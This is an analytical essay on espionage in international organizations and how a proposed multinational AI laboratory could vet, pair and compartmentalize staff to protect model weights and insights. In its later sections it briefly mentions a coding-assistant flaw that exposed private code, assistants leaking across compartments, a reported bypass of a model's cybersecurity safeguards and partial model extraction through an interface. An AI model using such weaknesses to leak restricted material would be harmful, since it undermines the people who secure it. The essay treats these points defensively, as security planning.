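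Fuchs fits the claim worst. Britain gave him a salary, citizenship and a good post at Harwell, and he betrayed it for a country where he had no job waiting. Sean Lester also fits it poorly, because he turned down unlimited leave on full pay and stayed to defend the League against its own Secretary-General. Pay and prospects explain a good deal about officials who expect to go back to a government job, but much less about people who act on conviction, whether they spy or refuse to.

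### Who found out

Most of the exposures depended on powers or sources that an international organization lacks, such as telephone taps and intercepted cables. Exposure is often attributed to defectors, decrypts or journalists rather than an organization's own checks. Fuchs, Rupp and the UNSCOM antennas fit this account well, if the Stasi's files count as a kind of defector, but it leaves out ordinary police work. The FBI caught Enger, Chernyayev and Zakharov with the help of people secretly cooperating with it.

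Khan's case fits least well, because his employer and reportedly Dutch intelligence suspected him while he was still in the Netherlands but did too little about it. Similarly, the Commission's security department dismissed a warning from its own staff about a Hungarian officer. Better checks would not have helped much in either case unless someone had been willing to act on the results.

### Lost secrets and lost trust

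A single case is enough to support the claim that political damage can exceed the value of what a spy takes. Nobody showed that the dismissed Americans had taken anything from the UN, yet the UN lost money, staff and much of its control over hiring Americans because of the affair. UNSCOM is a less certain example, because Iraq's obstruction and the bombing had probably ended it before the spying became public. An intercepted radio message and a government's trust also cannot be measured in the same unit.

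Khan's case is again the worst fit for this claim. The designs he took helped Pakistan towards a bomb, while the political damage to Urenco was small by comparison, and its three founding states stayed in the partnership.

Spying for an outsider gives the partners a common enemy, even if they blame one partner for carelessness, but when a member government is behind the spying, the others have to keep working with it. That may be why Urenco and NATO recovered fairly easily while UNSCOM did not, though three organizations are too few to base a rule on.

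### What the American studies found

Eight cases are too few for statistics. The only large, systematic body of evidence comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre founded in 1986 after the Navy radioman John Walker was caught spying. Its first report, in 1992, covered 117 Americans involved in espionage. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 and groups them by when they began spying.

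| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Had foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Had foreign business, professional or personal connections | 18% | 19% | 58% |

Herbig uses "divided loyalties" to mean a commitment to another country or cause that the person put before the United States. The table lists each person's only or strongest motive. When weaker motives are included, money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the latest group, and divided loyalties for 30.

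Taylor and Snow (1997) found similar results for the Cold War in *Cold War Spies*. Among 139 Americans charged with spying, money was the main motive in 55.4% of cases and ideology in 23.7%. They thought ideology had almost disappeared as a motive by the 1990s. Herbig's later cases suggest that this conclusion was premature, although her categories differ slightly from theirs.

Some of the change since 1990 reflects what the government chose to prosecute. In the two earlier groups, about 95% of people had committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing protected defence information to a foreign government. In the latest group the figure was 78%, because the government prosecuted more people for leaks, illegal exports and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Such cases can involve people with business abroad, which may explain part of the rise in foreign connections.

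A clearance system also misses people who never apply for a clearance. In the latest group, 43% held no clearance when they began spying. Over the whole period, 62 people had none when they began, and about a third of them worked with an accomplice who had access.

### Why the findings transfer poorly

The PERSEREC studies are about people who betrayed their own state. They cover outside-state spies such as Fuchs and Rupp fairly well, since those two also deceived the governments that had cleared them. They contain almost nothing about officials who spy on an international organization for their own government. An American who told the US government what he had learned at the UN would not normally be in the database, because the government would have no reason to charge him.

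In one of Herbig's examples, Tai Shen Kuo, a naturalized American, ran a small spy ring for China, and a Chinese intelligence officer named Yu Xin Kang carried his material to Beijing. The database includes Kuo but not Kang, because she was a Chinese national. Herbig remarks that Kang's loyalties "were not divided". The studies leave out people in Kang's position, who would be common in a laboratory run jointly by several states.

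Money would probably matter less there too. A foreign service often has to pay someone to betray his country, whereas a home state can appeal to patriotism and already controls an official's next job. The difference between volunteers and recruits is also less clear, because the Soviet officials at the UN were posted there.

The figures on foreign ties are the easiest to misuse because they cover only people who spied. There is no matching figure for the much larger number of Americans who had foreign relatives or connections and kept official secrets, so a security officer cannot judge from the 58% how dangerous a foreign connection is. In an international organization, where everyone has foreign colleagues, having a foreign connection would not even distinguish one employee from another.

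The findings on detection depend on a national police force. Surveillance and tips made up roughly three-fifths of the known methods of detection, though Herbig warns that public accounts of how spies were caught can be vague or even doctored. Taylor and Snow found at least 16 people since 1976 who had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and the FBI caught all of them. An international organization cannot watch embassies, and an official from a member state has no need to visit one secretly because he can meet his country's diplomats openly.

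Newer European research adds evidence but does not close this gap. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) analysed convictions from 2010 to 2021 because earlier work consisted mainly of single cases, mostly from English-speaking countries. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that a Swedish Defence Research Agency study linked 47 of 70 people convicted between 2008 and 2024 to Russia. China came second, with six cases, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. Convictions are again a poor guide to member-state espionage.

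### The spies nobody caught

All these studies count only spies who were discovered. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), the first PERSEREC report, included only those named in open sources, and Herbig says there are undoubtedly others. Discovery can take decades. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she later worked as a lawyer for several US government agencies. Her indictment did not become public until 2013.

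This delay can create false trends. Herbig calls it "heartening" that the share of spies who last five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest. But her data would omit anyone who began in 2008 and was still spying undetected in 2015, even though that person had already spied for more than five years. The decline may be real, but these figures are not enough to establish it.

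The people who get caught may also be worse at spying than those who don't. Taylor and Snow were amazed by how foolish many of their subjects had been, and worried that a skilled spy would be very hard to catch. They also credited a 1978 law on electronic surveillance with much of the rise in arrests in the 1980s. If they were right, the number of known spies depends partly on how hard the authorities look and what the law lets them do.

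All eight cases are on record because something went wrong or a government said it had. An organization without a scandal leaves no comparable record, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had good security, had nothing worth stealing or never noticed a theft. The number of these cases that support a claim therefore does not show how often the claim is true of international organizations in general.

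The selection of cases probably distorts the claim about exposure most. An organization that catches a spy through its own checks can quietly send him home, and both it and his government have good reason to say nothing. Public cases therefore make outside discovery look more common than it is. Successful vetting also rarely becomes public, because a candidate who fails a clearance never gets the job. Officials who keep their promises are hard to find too, and the Hungarians who refused to help are known mainly because journalists were looking for a spy ring.

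The record also omits spying that governments have kept secret. Investigators identified Rupp from the files of a collapsed state and Fuchs from cables that Soviet clerks had encrypted badly. A member state with careful clerks and a stable government could have spied on its partners just as much without appearing in the table.

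## Plans for a multinational AI laboratory and what its staff could take

A laboratory in which several states built advanced AI together would face most of the problems in the eight cases at once. The idea is still at the planning stage, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) found no direct precedent for it. The blueprint is one of three detailed plans, all of which cover funding, votes and computing power much more thoroughly than staff loyalty.

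### Three plans

Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers but too little computing power to compete with the United States and China alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an American-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the organization that set up global satellite communications in the 1960s. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote *Building CERN for AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a European institution named after the physics laboratory near Geneva and puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

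| | Bridge-power partnership | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would belong? | Middle powers, without the United States or China | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Others could buy in | EU and associated states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada |
| Who would decide? | Appointed leaders, overseen by the members | The United States, with 52% of votes, except on major decisions | A board of the members' political representatives, on strategy only |
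| Who would do the work? | Researchers at a few core sites | One or more companies under contract | In-house teams for sensitive work, partner institutions for most of the rest |
| What protects secrets? | Rules for sharing them among members | Encrypted weights, split among the founders | Two security tiers |
| Who would vet staff? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Wider vetting only as a later step |

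Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" leading researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, they count 87 who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left those countries long ago and may not want to return. They also expect researchers to join "in the service of their homelands and of humanity", but don't consider what happens when the two conflict. Members could contribute talent as well as money, which might mean lending experts to the laboratory.

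The blueprint notes that AI companies rely on trade secrets more than patents, and it proposes that members share the secrets they develop together. That would make some leaks less harmful, since a researcher who told his ministry about a shared technique would be telling it something it was entitled to know. But members would presumably keep some secrets to themselves, and the blueprint has no procedure for dealing with a researcher who passes those on.

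Forethought describes its plan as work in progress. The project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so most of the researchers would presumably be company employees. They would not owe the duties of an international civil servant unless their contracts added them. To stop the United States from taking over the project, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought also wants very strong security against theft by non-members, though it concedes that involving more countries could make secrets harder to keep. It encourages China to join as a non-founding member, which could mean that some spying by an outside state becomes spying by a member.

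Members of the original Intelsat had less reason to spy on it than members of the proposed AGI project would. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an American company managed Intelsat's system and hired other companies to develop the technology, but members had free access to all inventions and technical data. The draft treaty for the AGI project gives members profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips, but does not list technical data among the benefits. A member that wanted to learn how the models worked might therefore have to get the information from its nationals at the contractor.

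Petropoulos and colleagues propose the strictest secrecy. In their lower security tier, universities and companies across Europe would do much of the research. In the upper tier, in-house teams would handle work with possible military or criminal uses, with very little outside collaboration. Only full members would have access to the upper tier's models. The tiers therefore restrict access by project and country, but would not distinguish trustworthy researchers from untrustworthy ones from the same country. Petropoulos and colleagues also reject nationality requirements in hiring, because such requirements would make it harder to attract talent.

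Petropoulos and colleagues propose something tougher than anything in the UN Charter's article on staff. A member responsible for "unauthorized technology transfer" could lose its votes, its access to sensitive technology or, in serious cases, its membership. But they also count it as an advantage that scientists would "bring techniques back to their home institutions". A scientist returning to Madrid would need to know which techniques he was supposed to spread and which could get Spain expelled. That might be hard to judge in an institution where sharing information is meant to be the default.

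### Weights and insights

Staff could take model weights or algorithmic insights. The weights are a large file that a laboratory can keep on a few guarded servers. The insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind the models, scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, examines how a laboratory could lose such insights.

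Someone who steals the weights of a leading model can run it immediately, given enough chips. To use a stolen insight, a thief must first build it into a system, which takes chips, data and good engineers, but can then reuse it in one model after another. Member states would be unusually well placed to use stolen insights, because the laboratory would have recruited many of them for their engineers and computing power.

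Some insights can also be conveyed very briefly. Participants in the RAND study thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Victor Weisskopf had thought that a few pages of notes could give away the bomb. Other insights are much harder to take, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

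To show what is at stake, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a laboratory with a year's lead in techniques could do roughly as much with its chips as a rival with three times as many. The estimate is an average for the whole field and includes many published improvements, so it does not measure the value of any one secret. Rivals may also discover a technique for themselves within weeks. The estimate does not cover the current generation of models.

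Forethought's encryption scheme would protect the weights, but it wouldn't stop the contractor's researchers from taking the insights, because they would still know how they had trained the model. Protecting the weights would help a little to keep the insights secret, since an expert who obtained the model could work out some of the techniques behind it.

### Why people are the main worry

For the RAND report, twenty experts in AI and security took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely in their own time. They judged how feasible each method of theft would be for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable intelligence services. Follow-up interviews clarified their answers. The final list has 44 methods, most of which also apply to weights. Six are specific to insights, including learning from former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation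 and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

The workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human sources. Spies bribe, blackmail or plant some of these people, but employees also reveal information by accident at conferences and parties. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee.

These are opinions about what could happen, not a count of thefts. Still, the experts' overwhelming agreement about the danger from insiders is more persuasive because they disagreed about other things. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against powerful states.

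The RAND report is about companies protecting their secrets from outsiders. Several of the human methods of stealing them would be easier in a multinational laboratory. A foreign intelligence service has to get its candidate past a company's recruiters, but a member state might be able to nominate its candidate to the laboratory. A company can hope to have few former employees, but researchers would routinely leave the laboratory if they came on secondment. Their home states could then ask them what they had learned.

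Staff could also obtain secrets through the laboratory's own AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might show an employee material from a project he is not allowed to see. Abdul Qadeer Khan aroused suspicion by asking about technical matters outside his own work. A researcher today could ask an AI assistant such questions, and nobody would notice unless the laboratory kept and read records of the conversations.

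The RAND report sets out five levels of protection and advises laboratories that may need the higher ones to begin preparing personnel checks well in advance. The plan for CERN for AI fits poorly with this advice. It would introduce widespread clearances and more vetting only once AI had become much more dangerous, and by then many of the people to be vetted would already know the secrets. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that such changes would probably have to happen "under tremendous pressure".

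### American export controls

American export rules could prevent a laboratory from letting its foreign staff work, even if it trusted them completely. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that weapons manufacturers, chip companies and universities have worked under this "deemed export" rule for decades. An employer may need a separate licence for each person, and has to keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

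In June 2026 the US government applied the rule to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about the company's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers that night. Its own foreign employees also lost access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after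 two weeks of negotiations.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks, and called the order disproportionate. If Anthropic was right, its foreign employees lost access because of a flaw in the product, not because anyone doubted their loyalty. The order also treated British and Chinese employees alike.

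Such an order could affect a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a study which found that 38% of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Neither figure measures how many people the rule covers, because foreign-born researchers who have become American citizens are exempt and some of the foreign-educated were always American. The companies do not publish their own figures.

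Forethought's plan would be very vulnerable to American restrictions on foreign staff. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and an American company would probably do the work, but nationals of eight of the nine founding countries would count as foreigners there. A treaty could exempt them from the restrictions, but the draft does not. Congress might also override an exemption, as it did the wartime atomic agreements with Britain in 1946.

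The bridge powers would avoid part of this problem by building their laboratory elsewhere. But the June letter also covered re-exports and transfers abroad, so a laboratory in Paris or Toronto that relied on either model would have lost access too. Abecassis and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that foreign suppliers could cut off access. The episode supports their case for developing models independently, although the bridge powers would still need American chips.

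### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The closest arrangement to a shared laboratory may be the one Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026, when both said they would embed outside evaluators in their companies. The evaluators would work alongside the staff but answer to a different employer. An evaluator from a government institute would be in much the same position as a loaned expert at the UN. One from a private testing organization would have no ministry to report to, but might later work for a competitor.

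Evaluators also differ from international officials because their job includes reporting to outsiders. They would need clear rules about which findings they could pass on, because an explanation of why a model is dangerous may reveal how it works. The export rules could also apply to a foreign evaluator. Just Security points out that testing an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons or hacking could release controlled information to whoever runs the test.

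## How a multinational AI laboratory could vet, mix and compartmentalize staff

An AI company could watch a few outside evaluators closely, but a multinational laboratory would have to decide how far to trust its whole workforce. To compare safeguards, suppose that nine member states set up a laboratory with 1,000 staff, five of whom are spies. Nine is the number of founders in Forethought's plan. The other figures are guesses, because nobody knows what the real ones would be.

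### Who could vet the staff

The laboratory could rely on clearances from each person's home state, the host state or its own security office. The home state has the police and intelligence files, but it may also be the government that wants the secrets.

The host state can watch people on its own territory, and it has a good reason to catch anyone spying for the other eight members. But it knows little about a foreigner's early life and has no reason to expose its own nationals who report to it. It would also gain influence over hiring, as the United States did at the UN.

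The laboratory's own security office has the least reason to approve someone who will report to a government. It can interview former colleagues, ask about travel and contacts, and check which files people open, but it has no police records and cannot tap telephones.

The laboratory could use all three and keep the final decision for itself. It should ask governments for their reasons as well as their verdicts, as the FBI asked Britain to do in 1950. A home state might refuse to clear someone because he is a criminal, or because he once criticized the president. Criticizing the president would be a poor reason to reject him, and might even count in his favour.

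Requesting clearance for all staff when they join would also help. If the laboratory waited until someone moved to a sensitive post, the home state would learn from the request whom to approach, as may have happened at the European Commission. Clearing all 1,000 people at the start would be slower and more expensive, but it would reveal less about who holds the sensitive posts.

### What a screening test would find

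Suppose the laboratory gives everyone a test that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. The test would flag four of the five spies and about 100 of the 995 honest staff, so a person who failed would have only about a 4% chance of being a spy. If the laboratory dismissed everyone who failed, it would lose about a tenth of its workforce and still employ one spy.

When spies are rare, even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people. This is called the base-rate problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates it for the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and two ways of setting the test. The last column scales the council's results to the laboratory.

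| Setting | Spies caught, out of 10 | Honest people flagged, out of 9,990 | The same rates in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 4 spies and about 159 honest staff |
| Cautious | 2 | 39 | 1 spy and about 4 honest staff |

The invented test is therefore better than the council's sensitive setting, because it flags 10% of honest people rather than 16%. The council's figures were generous too, because it assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supported. The 57 usable studies it found all dealt with specific incidents, such as mock crimes. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about.

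If a second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about three spies and ten honest people would fail both. But the mistakes would probably be related, because someone whom the first test makes anxious is likely to be anxious again. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious studies of doing so. It advised agencies that used the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation.

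The polygraph would have further problems in a laboratory with nine member states. Some evidence suggests that truthful people from stigmatized groups can react the way liars are expected to, so the test could be unfair to staff from a country that the others distrust. A standard question is whether someone has ever given secrets to an unauthorized person. A scientist who believes his ministry is entitled to the secrets could answer no without feeling he was lying. A state could also train its spies to control their reactions.

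Testing might still deter some spies or lead them to confess, but this depends on people believing it works. If managers believe it too, they may relax their other precautions.

### Vetting by access

The laboratory could limit false accusations by investigating only people in sensitive posts. The US Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, similarly cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

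Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 staff can reach the most valuable secrets, and that two of the five spies have got into this group. Giving the invented test only to these 50 would catch one or two spies and flag about five honest people. About a quarter of those flagged would be spies, compared with 4% when everyone took the test. A security office could properly investigate six or seven people. Testing only this group would miss the three spies in less sensitive posts, but they would have less to steal.

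Just Security recommends that American AI companies vet employees according to their access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government watchlists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny. For them, companies could adapt the US government's clearance guidelines and continue checking after hiring.

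American arms export rules offer a precedent for vetting staff by their contacts instead of by nationality alone. For certain transfers, a company can rely on a host government's clearance or ask employees whether they regularly travel to particular countries, have business ties there, or stay in contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

A multinational laboratory would need to ask staff about ties to any government, including their own. A German scientist whose sister works for German intelligence might easily get a German security clearance, but the laboratory would want to know about the sister.

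Employment law could also restrict vetting. California requires an employer that commissions certain background reports to describe the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which campaigns against economic espionage, told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A treaty could exempt an international laboratory from such laws. But with a hundred false alarms, staff would need a way to challenge secret accusations, perhaps before a tribunal whose judges could see the evidence.

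### Pay, later jobs and asylum

The laboratory could also weaken a government's control over its nationals after they join. It could pay all salaries itself and ban government supplements, much as UNMOVIC's inspectors worked under UN contracts. A ministry then couldn't end someone's work by stopping his pay. Direct pay would be less effective against a government that made its nationals hand over their salaries, as Moscow did.

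The laboratory could bar staff from government jobs for, say, two years after they leave. A ministry would then find it harder to promise someone a post in exchange for information. The laboratory cannot control a ministry's hiring, so it would probably have to enforce the ban by holding back part of each person's pay until the two years were over. A determined government could reimburse the lost pay, and its officials could still meet staff informally.

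Such a bar would also put off good scientists who want to go home, and it would work against plans that rely on returning scientists to spread what they have learned. It therefore makes more sense for the 50 most sensitive posts than for all staff.

Some staff might want to refuse their government's demands but be afraid to. The laboratory's treaty could oblige other member states to admit staff under pressure and their close families, since the laboratory could not grant asylum itself. The laboratory could also guarantee the jobs of staff who report an approach from their government, which the UN did not do for Vladimir Yakimetz when he broke with Moscow. Relatives who stayed at home would still be at risk, and a government could send a false defector to win the laboratory's trust. But a scientist who was sure of keeping his job would have less to lose by reporting his own ministry.

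### Mixing nationalities

A spy usually needs to be alone with a file to copy it. If the laboratory requires two people from different states to be present, neither can secretly act for their own state without the other's help.

The laboratory should choose these pairs deliberately. If the nine states supplied equal numbers of staff, two people picked at random would share a nationality about 11% of the time. If one state supplied half the staff and the others shared the rest equally, the figure would rise to about 28%, mostly because of pairs from the large state. Deliberate pairing could avoid all such matches as long as no state supplied more than half of the available staff.

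Staff from different countries do not always have different interests. An American and a Briton might watch each other less carefully than an American and a South Korean would. Forethought chose the five English-speaking founding countries partly because they already share sensitive information. If each founding country supplied the same number of staff, about 31% of random pairs would consist of two people from these five countries.

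Pairing also protects files much better than it protects knowledge, because two people can make sure that neither copies the weights, but they can't know what the other tells his embassy outside work.

Mixing nationalities can even make it easier for a state to collect knowledge. Suppose the laboratory divides its staff at random into 50 teams of 20, each with its own secrets. If every state supplied the same number of staff, each would have someone in about 45 of the teams. If the laboratory deliberately put every nationality in every team, each state would have someone in all 50. A government could then gather every team's secrets from its own nationals, even if each scientist knew only his own team's work.

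As a compromise, the laboratory could limit each team to three nationalities. It could still form mixed pairs, but each state would have people in only about 17 of the 50 teams. Governments would argue about which teams their nationals joined, and two governments that shared their findings could cover up to twice as many teams. The laboratory would sometimes have to turn down the best person for a team because of their nationality.

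### How many people know a secret

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.995^n, where n is the number of people who know. That is about 13% for a secret known to 400 people and about 90% for one known to 20.

Even the small group of 20 has only about a 61% chance of keeping the secret for five years. Spies may also try harder to recruit people who know something valuable. If this raised each person's yearly risk of leaking to 2%, the group's chance of keeping the secret for even one year would fall to about 67%.

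The assumption of independence is false, especially in a laboratory that governments own, because a government can decide to question all its nationals at once. Suppose each of the nine governments has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year and always gets an answer. A secret known to people from all nine states would then have about a 39% chance of lasting the year, whether nine people knew it or 400. If people from only three states knew it, the chance would be about 73%. The laboratory should therefore count how many states' nationals know a secret, as well as how many people, when guarding against spying by member states.

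Leaks may cluster for other reasons too. One fake email can deceive a whole office, and a badly run team may have several unhappy members. Clustering can make a large group safer than first calculated, because ten leaks from one team may all give away the same secret. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the general advantage of telling fewer people.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) devised five security levels for protecting model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended them to algorithmic insights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a stronger attacker.

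| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Secure logins, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis, security training, exit procedures | Low |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
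| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, travel limits, reporting of relationships, searches at exits | Changes how the organization works |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, possibly living on site | Severe, with years of preparation |

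RAND's framework puts an insider acting alone at level 3. A scientist backed by his own government's intelligence service is a more serious threat, so a multinational laboratory would presumably need level 4 or 5 to protect its best secrets. Even level 5 is not a guarantee, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

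The measures at level 5 conflict with the purpose of a multinational laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit access to people cleared by one country and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff or governments. If each state supplied equal numbers of staff, only about 111 of the 1,000 could work on a given secret. The laboratory could give each state its own compartment, but that would give each government a complete secret and end the mixing of nationalities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also allow "an equivalent verification process" in their summary of level 5, but a laboratory without police files would struggle to show that its vetting was equivalent.

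Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks of compartments with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen. Her team has to decide which data to collect, so she wants to know how an efficient training method depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague posts the whole method in a chat channel that dozens of people can see. At level 2, her manager obtains a summary for her. At level 3, the summary leaves out the technique, and a monitoring system records the transfer.

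At level 5, Dr. Chen does not even know who works on the method. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a storage device to a handover point. She may well get the answer she asked for, but she cannot look through the method and notice something she had not thought to ask about. Rudolf Peierls gave a similar reason for telling Klaus Fuchs what the bomb project was trying to do.

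Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation is particularly hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The laboratory could reasonably accept this difficulty for a few techniques. If it applied level 5 to everything, its member states might do better research at home.

### AI assistants that cross compartments

An internal AI assistant that can search all the laboratory's code could undo much of this separation, and outsiders might exploit it too. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects.

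The obvious remedy is to give each compartment its own assistant, which can search only that compartment's files. The laboratory would also have to keep sensitive material from other compartments out of each assistant's training data, because restricting its file access does not remove what it learned in training. Fifty separate assistants would be expensive, and each would be less useful than one with access to the whole project.

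Just Security suggests that companies log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. In other industries, a record of who opened which file may be enough, but a model can produce sensitive information that no file contains. Anyone who could read all the logs would learn a good deal from every compartment, so the laboratory would have to divide access to them as well.

### Sharing a model without handing it over

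Member states could use the laboratory's models through an interface without receiving the weights, much as Urenco's partners use centrifuges without seeing the design. This approach is more promising for protecting weights than insights. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to its weights, so a laboratory can put the weights behind interfaces that make copying difficult. A model's architecture, the structure engineers choose before training, is much smaller and can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

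An interface would not hide a model completely. A model's answers reveal something about how it works, and researchers have extracted a small part of some OpenAI models through the ordinary customer interface. A thief who got the weights out would also need to know the architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. Like Urenco's arrangement, an interface hides the design from users but not from the scientists who build the model.

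Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them, but only "if technically feasible". A related method, threshold cryptography, already exists for secret keys and appears at RAND's level 3. The key to the weights could be divided into nine shares, one per founder, so that unlocking the weights would take at least six. Any four founders could then block the other five. The five English-speaking founders would need only one more partner to unlock the weights.

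To run the model, the laboratory's computers normally have to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. Special chips can keep data hidden from a computer's operator, but the members would have to trust the chips and their manufacturer. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut the data centres down. The switches could stop a host government from using the laboratory's computers, but they would not retrieve weights it had already copied.

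Split weights could therefore prevent a government from quietly taking a stored model. They are less reliable for a model that runs all day.

### Four ways to organize the laboratory

The safeguards fit together differently depending on how the laboratory chooses its staff and what it lets member states see.

| | Independent career staff | Nationally cleared staff | Lead state with restricted partners | Open access for members |
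|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets? | The laboratory, with help from governments | Each home state | The lead state | Each member vets the people it lets in |
| How safe is it against members? | Better, because staff depend less on home states | Poor | Good against partners, but not against the lead state | Members have little left to steal |
| How safe is it against outsiders? | Depends on help from governments | Depends on the weakest member | Probably the best of the four | Probably the worst |
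| What is the main drawback? | Slow to build | One corrupt clearance office can harm everyone | Partners pay for secrets they cannot see | Far more people know each secret |
| What is the closest precedent? | UNMOVIC | NATO | The Manhattan Project | The original Intelsat |

Having each member government clear its own nationals would be the easiest system to arrange, because governments already have clearance offices, but it is the weakest protection against spying by those governments.

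A lead state could come closest to RAND's security level 5. If it supplied 500 of the 1,000 staff, it could clear them and keep everyone else out of the most sensitive work. The partners would then have a strong motive to spy, because they would be paying for research they could not see. They would also have no protection if the lead state kept the results for itself, as the United States largely did after 1945.

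An independent career service would give staff the best reasons to resist their governments, especially if the laboratory paid them directly and promised them refuge. However, the service would take years to build, and AI techniques can go out of date in months. The laboratory would also have to persuade leading researchers to give up other careers, and some would leave anyway.

Open access would remove most of the motive for espionage by member states, the kind that clearances are worst at preventing. But it would also make leaks to outsiders more likely. If each of the nine members let 100 people at home see a technique, 900 more people would know it. If each of them had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that none did would be about 1%.

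Open access seems best for most general techniques, because member governments would probably learn them from their own scientists anyway. The laboratory could keep the model weights behind an interface and put a few dangerous techniques, such as those that help with weapons, in small compartments run by career staff. This arrangement would work only if the members agreed in advance which techniques belonged in the compartments. A government that suspected the others of hiding useful work there would have a reason to start spying again.

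### Whether such a laboratory could be secure

A sceptic could object that governments should not build advanced AI together because no arrangement will keep secrets among the nationals of nine states. This objection has considerable support. Forethought itself accepts that more participants could make security harder, and RAND's highest security level relies on a single country's clearances. A laboratory that belongs to one state also has no fellow members who might spy on it.

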